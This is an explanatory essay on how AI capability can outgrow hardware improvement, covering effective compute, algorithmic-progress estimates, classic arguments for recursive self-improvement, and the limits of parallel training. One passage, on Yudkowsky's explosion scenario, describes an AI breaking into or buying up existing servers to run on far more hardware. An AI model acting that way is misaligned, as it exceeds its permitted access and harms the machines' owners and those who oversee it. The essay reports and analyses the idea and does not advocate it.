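# Networked computers and self-modifying code as sources of AI growth beyond hardware improvement

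## What does it mean for AI to grow faster than its hardware?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips, which have improved steadily for decades, but the systems have improved much faster. Developers link thousands of chips to work on one job, run many copies of a system at the same time, and rewrite the software to get more out of the same chips. AI systems now write part of that software, so a system might be able to improve itself, and the improved version might then do the same. Comparing these sources of growth with each other and with better chips requires a common unit.

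Hardware growth means improvement in the computing power of a single chip, or in how much computing power a dollar buys. The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Engineers usually quote the interval as two years, which means growth of about 1.4 times a year, or 32 times a decade. AI chips have kept close to that pace, as Rahman (2024) reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Performance per dollar has lately risen somewhat faster. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimates that it grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then grew at a rate of roughly one doubling per year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

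### Effective compute as a product

Developers make an AI model by training it: they feed it examples and adjust the numbers inside it, its weights, until its outputs improve. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Effective compute, as Anson Ho defines it in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates (2026), is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. Physical compute itself has four factors, so the whole product has five:

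**effective compute = performance per chip × number of chips × running time × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic speed that a job actually uses. Meta trained the language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so the cluster's maximum speed was about 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that the training run took 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). That would take 27 days at full speed and 67 days at 40% utilisation, an illustrative figure.

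Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and every existing cluster can train twice as many such models in the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

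Because the factors multiply, the logarithms of their growth rates add. Base 2 is convenient because it counts doublings. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of how fast each physical factor has grown in the largest training runs since 2018, and a cautious figure of threefold growth a year for algorithmic efficiency.

| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 1.41× | 0.50 |
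| Number of chips | 1.69× | 0.76 |
| Running time | 1.53× | 0.61 |
| Utilisation | 1.1× | 0.14 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 1.58 |
| **Effective compute** | **12×** | **3.59** |

Hardware growth in the strict sense accounts for half a doubling out of more than three and a half. The utilisation figure is the least certain of the physical figures because it comes from only 22 models. Multiplying the four physical rows gives growth of 4.0 times a year. This is slightly below the 4.17 that Epoch AI gets by measuring training compute directly, because different models are missing different data.

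More recent figures give a higher total. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year if algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold, or 50-fold if it improves 10-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in effective compute at about 10-fold a year and describes that figure as conservative. The estimates differ almost entirely because of the figure used for algorithmic efficiency.

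### Better chips or more of them?

Leaving utilisation aside, Epoch AI attributes about 27% of the growth in physical compute since 2018 (on a logarithmic scale) to better chips, about 41% to a larger number of chips, and the remaining third to longer runs. Joining more chips together has therefore contributed roughly one and a half times as much as improving them. The share from chip numbers rises to 48% when Epoch AI narrows its sample from the top ten models to the top five.

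Rahman's cluster sizes show the same thing in absolute terms. Google trained a network on 800 graphics chips in 2016, and Meta trained one on 16,384 in 2024. By late 2026 the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, although a single training run there may use less than that.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's figures, training costs have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year, while training compute has grown by a factor of 5. Dividing 5 by 3.5 leaves a factor of about 1.4 a year from cheaper computing, which is close to the hardware trend.

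None of the physical factors except chip performance looks able to grow indefinitely at its recent rate. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Running time has a softer limit. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because a developer who waits can start later with better tools. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. The number of chips depends on supply, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold a year in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Engineering also limits how many chips can usefully share a job, chiefly because of the time they spend exchanging data.

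### How fast does software improve?

Here the measurements get much worse. The most careful early estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error L at guessing the next word from its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D. They then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more as the years pass:

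L = a / N_eff^α + b / D_eff^β

The "effective" quantities N_eff and D_eff grow exponentially with the calendar year even when the real N and D stay constant. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so their growth rates add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The fit implies that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold reduction each year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a 22,000-fold gain from software, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that no pair of models in their data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold.

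Two years later, Ho's best guess in the Gradient Updates essay was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6× a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates from 3× to 60×. These estimates largely measure different quantities, so the differences between them are not all disagreement.

The gap is partly due to a difference in scope. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's later figure also includes post-training, in which the model learns to follow instructions and to reason at length before answering. He puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. But there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend, so the increase from 3 to 10 relies heavily on judgement.

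Estimates also depend on the method. Instead of fitting an equation, one can pick a level of capability and measure how fast compute falls across the successive models that reach it. This can go badly wrong with only a handful of models per level. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If compute kept falling at that monthly rate, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year. Medians across many levels are more sensible, and Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate, which uses this approach, has a median of 16 times a year.

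The equation-fitting approach also has a weakness, because it assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds differences of up to 61-fold in the compute that different models need for the same capability. If the developers with the most compute also have the best software, a fit can easily attribute the effect of software to compute, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's estimates, and Ho concedes the objection may be devastating.

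Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce something that a larger model can already do. It tends to be faster than progress at the frontier because developers who are catching up can train on the larger model's outputs, a technique known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its parent model BERT with 3% of the training compute. Such gains help developers catch up, but they do not let the leading developer train a model better than its best one with the same compute. Catch-up rates therefore do not belong in the product formula for frontier progress. Distillation probably doesn't explain all catch-up progress, though, as Ho notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

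The estimate also depends on the starting point. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with individual innovations removed and extrapolated the results to larger ones. They estimated that algorithmic progress amounted to a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold per year, and found that much of the gain appears only at large scale.

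Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the pre-training rate with a figure of 3.22 times a year, derived from the falling price of running finished models, and treats their closeness as confirmation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, objects to this kind of comparison because making models cheaper to run and making them cheaper to train are separate achievements, and distillation explains most of the drop in running costs. The objection seems right. For frontier training, 3 times a year is a defensible working figure for pre-training alone, and 10 times a year is plausible for everything combined, though with much weaker support.

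### Three kinds of faster growth

"AI will grow faster than its hardware" can describe three quite different futures. Suppose that, left alone, some measure of AI doubles every year.

| Case | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: ×2 every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| One-off multiplication: an extra ×4 in year 2 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
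| Higher constant growth: ×3 every year | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 |
| Rising growth: ×2, ×3, ×4, ×5, ×6 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |

In year 3 the last three cases stand at 32, 27 and 24, but their order later reverses, and the case that is lowest in year 3 pulls away from the others. Anyone who has only a short stretch of data and looks only at the level reached will struggle to tell the three apart.

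Many software gains are one-off. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out the arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, perfecting it can double its speed, but no further gain is possible after that. Building a bigger cluster is also a one-off step, and it adds to the growth rate only if somebody builds an even bigger one every year.

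AI may have shifted to higher constant growth after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has since risen by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Talk of an intelligence explosion refers to a growth rate that itself rises. Suppose researchers and compute are held fixed, and algorithmic efficiency, A, improves each year by an amount proportional to A^ε. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(ε−1), so as A increases, the growth rate falls if ε is below 1, stays constant if ε is exactly 1, and rises if ε is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the last case self-sustaining acceleration. The inputs must be fixed because a company that doubles its research staff every year may see its software improve faster and faster even if earlier improvements don't help it make later ones.

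The historical record does not show a clear acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested whether algorithmic progress in language models sped up after various dates between 2016 and 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017, but had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

### What a system can change in itself

Self-modification is when a system changes its own scaffold, training code or weights. It becomes recursive self-improvement when each improved version carries out the next round of changes. People use the second term loosely, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that some definitions would include almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. It helps to specify whether the scaffold, the training code or the weights are changing.

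The outermost layer is the scaffold, the ordinary program around a language model that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. Changing the scaffold requires no training and takes effect at the next run. A better scaffold gets more out of a finished model without directly raising any of the five factors. Researchers sometimes express such gains as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. On this measure, Ho's survey of the literature lists gains of 5- to 30-fold for typical single improvements made after pre-training, which include changes to the scaffold.

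The next layer below that is the code that trains the model and the code that serves it to users. One example is FlashAttention, which organises a central calculation in language models so that the chip spends less time moving data. Gundlach and colleagues note that it saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. In the product formula, it therefore raises utilisation but doesn't change algorithmic efficiency.

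The weights store what the model has learned. A system can change its own weights by generating new training examples and training further on them. The compute this requires depends on how much training it does.

The deepest layer is the learning algorithm, which includes the model's architecture, the rule that adjusts the weights, and the method for choosing data. The largest historical gains came from this layer. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the architecture that language models have used since 2017, with a gain equivalent to 7.2 times the compute, with an uncertainty interval of 3.3 to 45.7. A model that proposes a change to this layer doesn't benefit from it, because someone has to train a new model first, which takes months at the frontier. Small trial runs are quicker, but many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one.

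## Why were networking and self-modification expected to speed up AI?

The argument for recursive self-improvement goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

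In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument, Chalmers (2010) fills in the steps. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design a better machine than any that people could design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one better than itself, and the same reasoning then applies to its successor.

This reasoning does not specify how much each machine improves on the last. If the first machine beats its designers by 10 points on some scale, the second adds 5, the third adds 2.5, and the gains keep halving, then every generation is better than the last but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good may have claimed less than later writers attributed to him. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, interprets him as mostly concerned with how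 the explosion begins, and less with how fast or how far it goes.

### Solomonoff's equation

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning from data, quantified the process twenty years later. (Thorstad, a later critic, counts both men among the idea's defenders.) In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of computer scientists, which grows once machines become as capable as they are. When there are as many of these machines as human computer scientists, the total has doubled, so costs halve every two years.

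His model has three quantities:

- c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, with x = 1 at the start.
- R is the yearly spending on research machines. At R = 1 and starting prices, a year's budget buys machines equal to the whole human community.

Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

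The first equation multiplies spending by what a dollar buys. In the second, each researcher contributes a fixed percentage improvement per year. To match a doubling every four years when c = 1, A must be (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

To combine them, rewrite the second equation as dx/dt = A c x. The first gives x = (dc/dt)/R, so dx/dt = (A/R) c (dc/dt). Integrating from the starting values gives x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1), and putting this back into the first equation gives:

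dc/dt = R + (A/2)(c² − 1)

When c is large, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to c². Each doubling of the community then takes about half as long as the one before, so the doubling times have a finite sum, like the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, and the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive budget. Solomonoff gave figures of 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Exact integration gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the infinity by only about 17 years, because human researchers keep making the machines cheaper in the meantime.

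To date the infinity, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price kept halving at the same rate, they would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity around 2036 if the necessary software exists. He didn't take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations are no longer valid. He instead estimated a growth factor of at least 100 over those eleven years.

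Solomonoff named the continued exponential fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. More precisely, the infinity depends on the second equation, in which a fixed number of researchers delivers the same percentage improvement every year, forever. If each researcher instead added a fixed *amount* of computing power per dollar, so that dx/dt = A c, then c and x would still reinforce each other but would grow only exponentially, at a rate that approaches √(AR). With R = 0.1, they would eventually double every 5.3 years and would not reach infinity in finite time.

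The history of chips supports this assumption less than it seems to. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, noted that a new chip took about 400 engineers, that a modern factory could cost over $2 billion, and that the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development. All these figures had grown, and Bostrom warned that progress could slow if funding levelled off. If steady progress required ever more effort, a community of constant size would have improved chips more and more slowly, and Solomonoff's model overstates what extra machines would add.

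Solomonoff's feedback loop also depends on buying new machines. It speeds up hardware growth, but we can't infer from it whether AI could keep improving on the chips it already has.

### What would connecting machines add?

In Solomonoff's main model, a thousand machines count as a thousand researchers. He reconsidered this after making his final corrections. He wrote that two scientists working more or less independently produce about twice as much as one, but two who communicate very well produce far more. People communicate mostly in words, through very low-capacity channels, and have poor access to each other's non-verbal concepts. The parts of one large machine could communicate quickly and in complete detail, so a machine with n times the processing capacity should do much more than n times the science.

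He offered no measurement for this. He also admitted he might have underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, and thought the two corrections would partly cancel. His afterthought is an early statement of the case for high-bandwidth networks, but it describes parts of a single mind. Separate agents that exchange messages may not get the same benefit.

In his paper, Bostrom is more cautious about networking. He defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and he allows that it could be "an ensemble of networked computers". His definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are much worse than a human brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time.

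The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. Bostrom describes a project that aimed to reach 10 trillion over the Internet. It would have 100,000 volunteers install a screen saver that let a central computer assign work to their machines. This approach suits tasks that are easy to split up, such as breaking a code by trying every key, and he expected it to work better as bandwidth improved. He thought brain simulations should also be relatively easy to split up. Yet he leaves distributed brain simulation out of his forecast and treats networking only as one more reason to expect computing power to keep following Moore's law.

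He also played down buying more chips, the simplest way to get more computing power. The US government had ordered a $94 million machine twice as powerful as the leading one, and he concluded that even massive extra funding would bring only a very modest increase in the short term. He was too pessimistic, since most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending.

Bostrom expected a positive feedback loop once AI reached human level, with AIs helping to build better AIs. He argued that even without new software, doubling hardware speed every 18 months would soon produce a mind with roughly human abilities that thinks much faster, which he called weak superintelligence. Developers could also copy skills from one AI to another. Solomonoff had already argued that training the first very intelligent machine is expensive but training the next is cheap, because its memory can come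 from the first. Copying is the least speculative of these advantages because it doesn't require a smarter designer or a faster chip.

### Engineers that run on their own chips

Solomonoff's loop worked by adding researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, gave a version in which the number of researchers stays the same and they think faster. His web essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, which Yudkowsky (1996) announced on a mailing list that November, contains an example that Chalmers quotes. It begins: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." A subjective year is a year as the researchers experience it. Two years after AIs reach human equivalence, their speed doubles. They now fit two years of work into one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, then three months, and so on:

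2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) years have passed. A 128-fold increase in speed takes 3.97 years, so most of the change comes near the end, and physical limits could stop the series at a few hundredfold without changing the outcome much. But the total stays under four years only if every stage of making a chip speeds up along with the designers. Suppose manufacturing takes six months of the first two years and never gets faster. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and so on, approaching six months each. Speed grows at most fourfold a year, and there is no four-year limit. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

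Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, argues that Moore's law mostly lacks this feedback, even though chip engineers already use computers. He compares the situation to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the payments. His income rises once, to $100,500. For it to grow exponentially, he has to keep reinvesting the payments and the payments on those investments. One can test for a strong loop by suddenly adding to the accumulated wealth and checking whether the rate of earning rises too.

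Yudkowsky applies the same test to Intel. He guessed that if its engineers in 2008 had received computers from 2018, sealed so that they couldn't learn how the machines were designed, the next doubling would have taken 17 months instead of the usual 18. With computers from 1998, he guessed, it would have taken 19. But if the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they design, chips from six doublings ahead would immediately make them work 64 times as fast.

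If y is the subjective time spent on research so far and computing speed grows as e^y, then subjective time passes at the rate

dy/dt = e^y

with the solution y = −ln(C − t), which reaches infinity at the finite time C. This is the 1996 series in continuous form. The 2008 version can also handle an obstacle. If chip progress stalls for ten subjective years while the researchers are running 64 times as fast as people, the stall lasts about eight weeks on the calendar. Yudkowsky stressed that the scenario was unrealistic and that he was only illustrating what a strong loop looks like.

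In the comments, one reader argued that nobody could design a modern chip on 1998 hardware, because the design needs enormous simulations. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link old machines into clusters and spend somewhat more, though he acknowledged that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Neither had figures from inside a chip company. The economist Robin Hanson also objected, pointing out that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating, and that the model left out the usual parts of even simple growth models. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop need not accelerate. A compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, can optimise itself once, but repeating the process brings no further gain. Whether a system keeps improving after the first gain depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

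### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses computing power or better algorithms to do intellectual work, then uses that work to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds. Chalmers had already stated a similar condition, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

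Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he denies that the analogy proves anything. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, and k is the average number of neutrons that result from one neutron. In the Chicago reactor k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the return from each round and the delay before the next. For an AI, that delay is much shorter after a change to the scaffold than after a change to the architecture.

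He sets out three positions on the AI equivalent of k:

| Return | Argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1: "fizzle" | Most tasks need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance | Self-improvement quickly peters out |
| k slightly above 1: "combustion" | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially; one AI is a tiny part of it | Economic growth speeds up gradually |
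| k well above 1: "explosion" | Evolution produced large gains in human intelligence without exponentially more effort, and people could never redesign their own brains | An AI improves far faster than people ever did |

Self-improvement fizzles out if work w improves performance by only the natural log of w. If an AI does 1,000 units of work each round, plus the gain from the previous round, its first three rounds yield gains of 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. The first reinvestment adds about 0.1% and later ones add almost nothing.

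In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the AI doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. It can improve its own code, or it can pay for or break into large numbers of existing servers and run on hundreds or thousands of times as much hardware. The servers are a one-off gain, because an AI that has taken over every machine within reach can't do it again. Yudkowsky also assumes the AI will use its new abilities to invent molecular manufacturing and build faster processors, a much bigger assumption than access to servers. He calls his summary of the evidence from evolution incredibly oversimplified.

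### The bootstrap fallacy

By the 2000s, AI researchers had spent half a century trying to write programs that improve themselves, with discouraging results. Many called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reviews their reasons. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and general-purpose programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest, but both stopped making progress. Solomonoff reported in 1985 that Lenat could not get Eurisko to devise good heuristics, or rules of thumb, for itself.

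A second argument is that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it, and that humans don't show runaway self-improvement either. A third is that a learner fast enough to be useful will eventually get stuck. Any learner needs assumptions, called inductive bias, to generalise from examples, and stronger assumptions make learning faster but narrow what the system can learn.

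Hall accepts that much of this applies to individuals, but offers the scientific community as a counterexample. A scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and may be committed to the wrong assumptions. The community can try many assumptions until some fit, and it has no obvious upper limit on what it can learn. If engineers can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but only once there are many AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff should be slower than people feared.

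His reply shows that unlimited learning is possible in principle, but not how fast it would happen, because science grew rapidly while the number of scientists was also growing. He expected a slow takeoff partly because he predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but AI systems already write part of the software used to build their successors.

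### Exponential at most?

*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 piece by computer scientist Ed Felten for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially, and that even faster-than-exponential growth need not reach infinity. AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the first claim in the comments. Population growth rose over history from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and eventually 1%, and most measures of human output show a similar pattern. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but he thought the practical question was whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year. He seems right that growth has sped up over the long run, although he also says that economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950.

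In his second CITP post, Felten doubts that self-improvement would produce even exponential growth. Chess programs gained Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, in nearly a straight line for over thirty years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. He suggests that if designing machines is like playing chess, intelligence I might grow according to dI/dt ∝ log I. A machine with an intelligence of 10,000 would then improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 100. Over time T, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

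The chess example depends heavily on the scale used to measure skill. A player with a 100-point Elo lead should score about 64%, and every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. We can't infer from chess which scale is right for measuring the ability to design better machines.

In the form used earlier, a system improves at a rate proportional to A^ε, and growth accelerates if ε is above 1. The positions of Yudkowsky, Solomonoff and Felten imply different values of ε, which none of them measured. For Yudkowsky's engineers running on their own chips, ε is 2. For Solomonoff's computing power per dollar, it approaches 1.5 once machines far outnumber people, given steady spending on new machines. In Felten's formula, it is close to 0.

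### Is a faster mind a smarter one?

Several of these arguments don't distinguish speed from intelligence. Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, although each would strengthen the other if they happened together. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in his 2008 post. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but a chimpanzee with four years to think can't do what a human does in one.

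Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, developed the distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers. He argues that if a simulated society and its whole environment speed up together, its members notice only that the outside world appears to slow down. An outside observer sees the society do far more work per calendar year, but it solves no problem that it couldn't have solved at the old speed with enough time.

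Speed alone could still matter a great deal. Hall calculated that if Moore's law continued, hardware of the same cost would run a human-level AI 1,000 times as fast after ten years, fast enough to produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. He left open whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would begin to improve itself exponentially.

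## Why does adding chips to a training run stop paying off?

Larger clusters have contributed more than better chips to the growth of training compute. Whether they can keep doing so depends on how much of a training run extra chips can speed up. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, pointed out that most jobs include steps that must follow one another, and that extra processors don't make those steps any faster. The serial fraction, s, is the share of its time that a single processor would spend on them. With N processors, Amdahl's law gives:

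speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours and 5 of those hours are serial, so s is 5%. A thousand processors cut the other 95 hours to less than 6 minutes, but the job still takes 5.1 hours, a speed-up of 19.6. The speed-up can't exceed 20, however many processors are added. The first hundred give 16.8, so the next nine hundred add only 2.8.

John Gustafson, of Sandia National Laboratories, replied in 1988 that people usually use a bigger machine to run a bigger job in about the same time, rather than just to finish the old job sooner. Suppose a thousand processors run for 100 hours and spend 5 of them on serial steps. In the other 95 hours they do work that would take a single processor 95,000 hours, so the speed-up is about 950. With N processors, the speed-up is s + (1 − s)N, where s is now the serial share of the time on the large machine.

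Both formulas are correct, but Amdahl's assumes a fixed job size and Gustafson's assumes a fixed running time. Gustafson's law applies if the extra work is worth doing and the serial part doesn't grow with the job. AI developers have mostly behaved as he described, using larger clusters to train larger models on more data, but the serial part of training also grows with the job.

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss language model of the same name, describes tests of both cases on 32 to 4,096 chips. In one test, the amount of text per step grew in proportion to the number of chips, as in Gustafson's case. In the other, it stayed the same, as in Amdahl's, and the largest cluster was 80% efficient, so 128 times as many chips worked about 102 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives that result if the serial fraction is 0.2% of the time on 32 chips. On the same assumption, another tenfold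 increase in chips would make training only 3.5 times as fast. This is a rough extrapolation, because much of the loss comes from communication, which doesn't behave exactly like a fixed serial fraction.

### Four ways to divide the work

Training is a long series of updates to the model's weights. Each update uses a batch of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The text passes through the model's layers in order, and each layer multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which has one number for each weight, showing how to adjust that weight.

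Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, list four ways to divide this work among chips, and argue that these cover every way of splitting up the matrix multiplications:

| Method | What each chip or group gets | What it must exchange | Total numbers exchanged per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and part of the batch | Gradients, once per update | 2P(n − 1) |
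| Tensor parallelism | Part of every matrix | Partial results, after every one or two multiplications | 4bLw(n − 1) |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Layer outputs, at each boundary between groups | 2bw(n − 1) |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts" in each layer | Layer outputs, on the way to the next expert | 2bw(L − 1)(n − 1)/n |

Here n is the number of ways the work is split, P the number of weights, b the batch size in tokens, L the number of blocks of layers and w the width of a layer. The tensor formula applies when n is modest. Expert parallelism applies only to "mixture of experts" models, in which each layer has many alternative sub-networks and a small router selects which ones process each token.

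The three methods require very different amounts of communication. Suppose a model with 121 billion weights in 100 blocks, a width of 12,288 and a batch of 4.2 million tokens is divided 64 ways by data, 8 by pipeline and 8 by tensor, on 4,096 chips. (Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model, was trained with the same division.) By these formulas, the tensor-parallel chips exchange 144 trillion numbers per update, the data-parallel copies 15 trillion and the pipeline stages 0.7 trillion. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a single server, where Nvidia's NVLink connects the chips at high speed, and use the slower network between servers for data and pipeline parallelism.

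Combining methods also reduces communication. With data parallelism alone, 4,096 chips would exchange about 990 trillion numbers per update, compared with 160 trillion when the methods are combined, even if each chip had room for the whole model. This is because the communication each method requires grows roughly with the number of ways it splits the work, while the number of chips is the product of all the splits.

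### Adding up across thousands of chips

Data and tensor parallelism both rely on an operation called the all-reduce, in which each chip starts with a partial sum and ends with the total. Suppose four chips each have a list of four numbers. Each chip first receives the numbers in one position of the list from the other three chips and adds them to its own. It then receives the three totals that the other chips have computed. In all, each chip receives six numbers, or 1.5 for each number in its list.

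With N chips, each receives 2(N − 1)/N words for every word they share, which approaches 2 as N grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that no way of exchanging partial sums between chips can lower this figure. At least N − 1 messages must arrive before any chip has the full total, and the other N − 1 chips then need at least one more message each. Network switches that do some of the addition can roughly halve the load on the chips.

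An all-reduce across a thousand chips therefore sends each chip only slightly more data than one across ten. But if the batch stays the same and ten times as many chips share it, each chip does a tenth of the arithmetic between all-reduces and still receives about two numbers for every weight it holds. Software can hide communication by doing arithmetic at the same time, but only if the arithmetic takes at least as long as the communication.

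Both limited bandwidth and latency can slow a training run. Bandwidth is the amount of data that a link can carry per second, and latency is the delay before a message arrives, however short the message. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of how engineers trained Apertus, reports that communication became the main bottleneck once training was correct and stable. Each exchange had a fixed latency, so frequent small exchanges slowed large runs even when there was enough bandwidth. The engineers combined many small gradient exchanges into fewer, larger ones.

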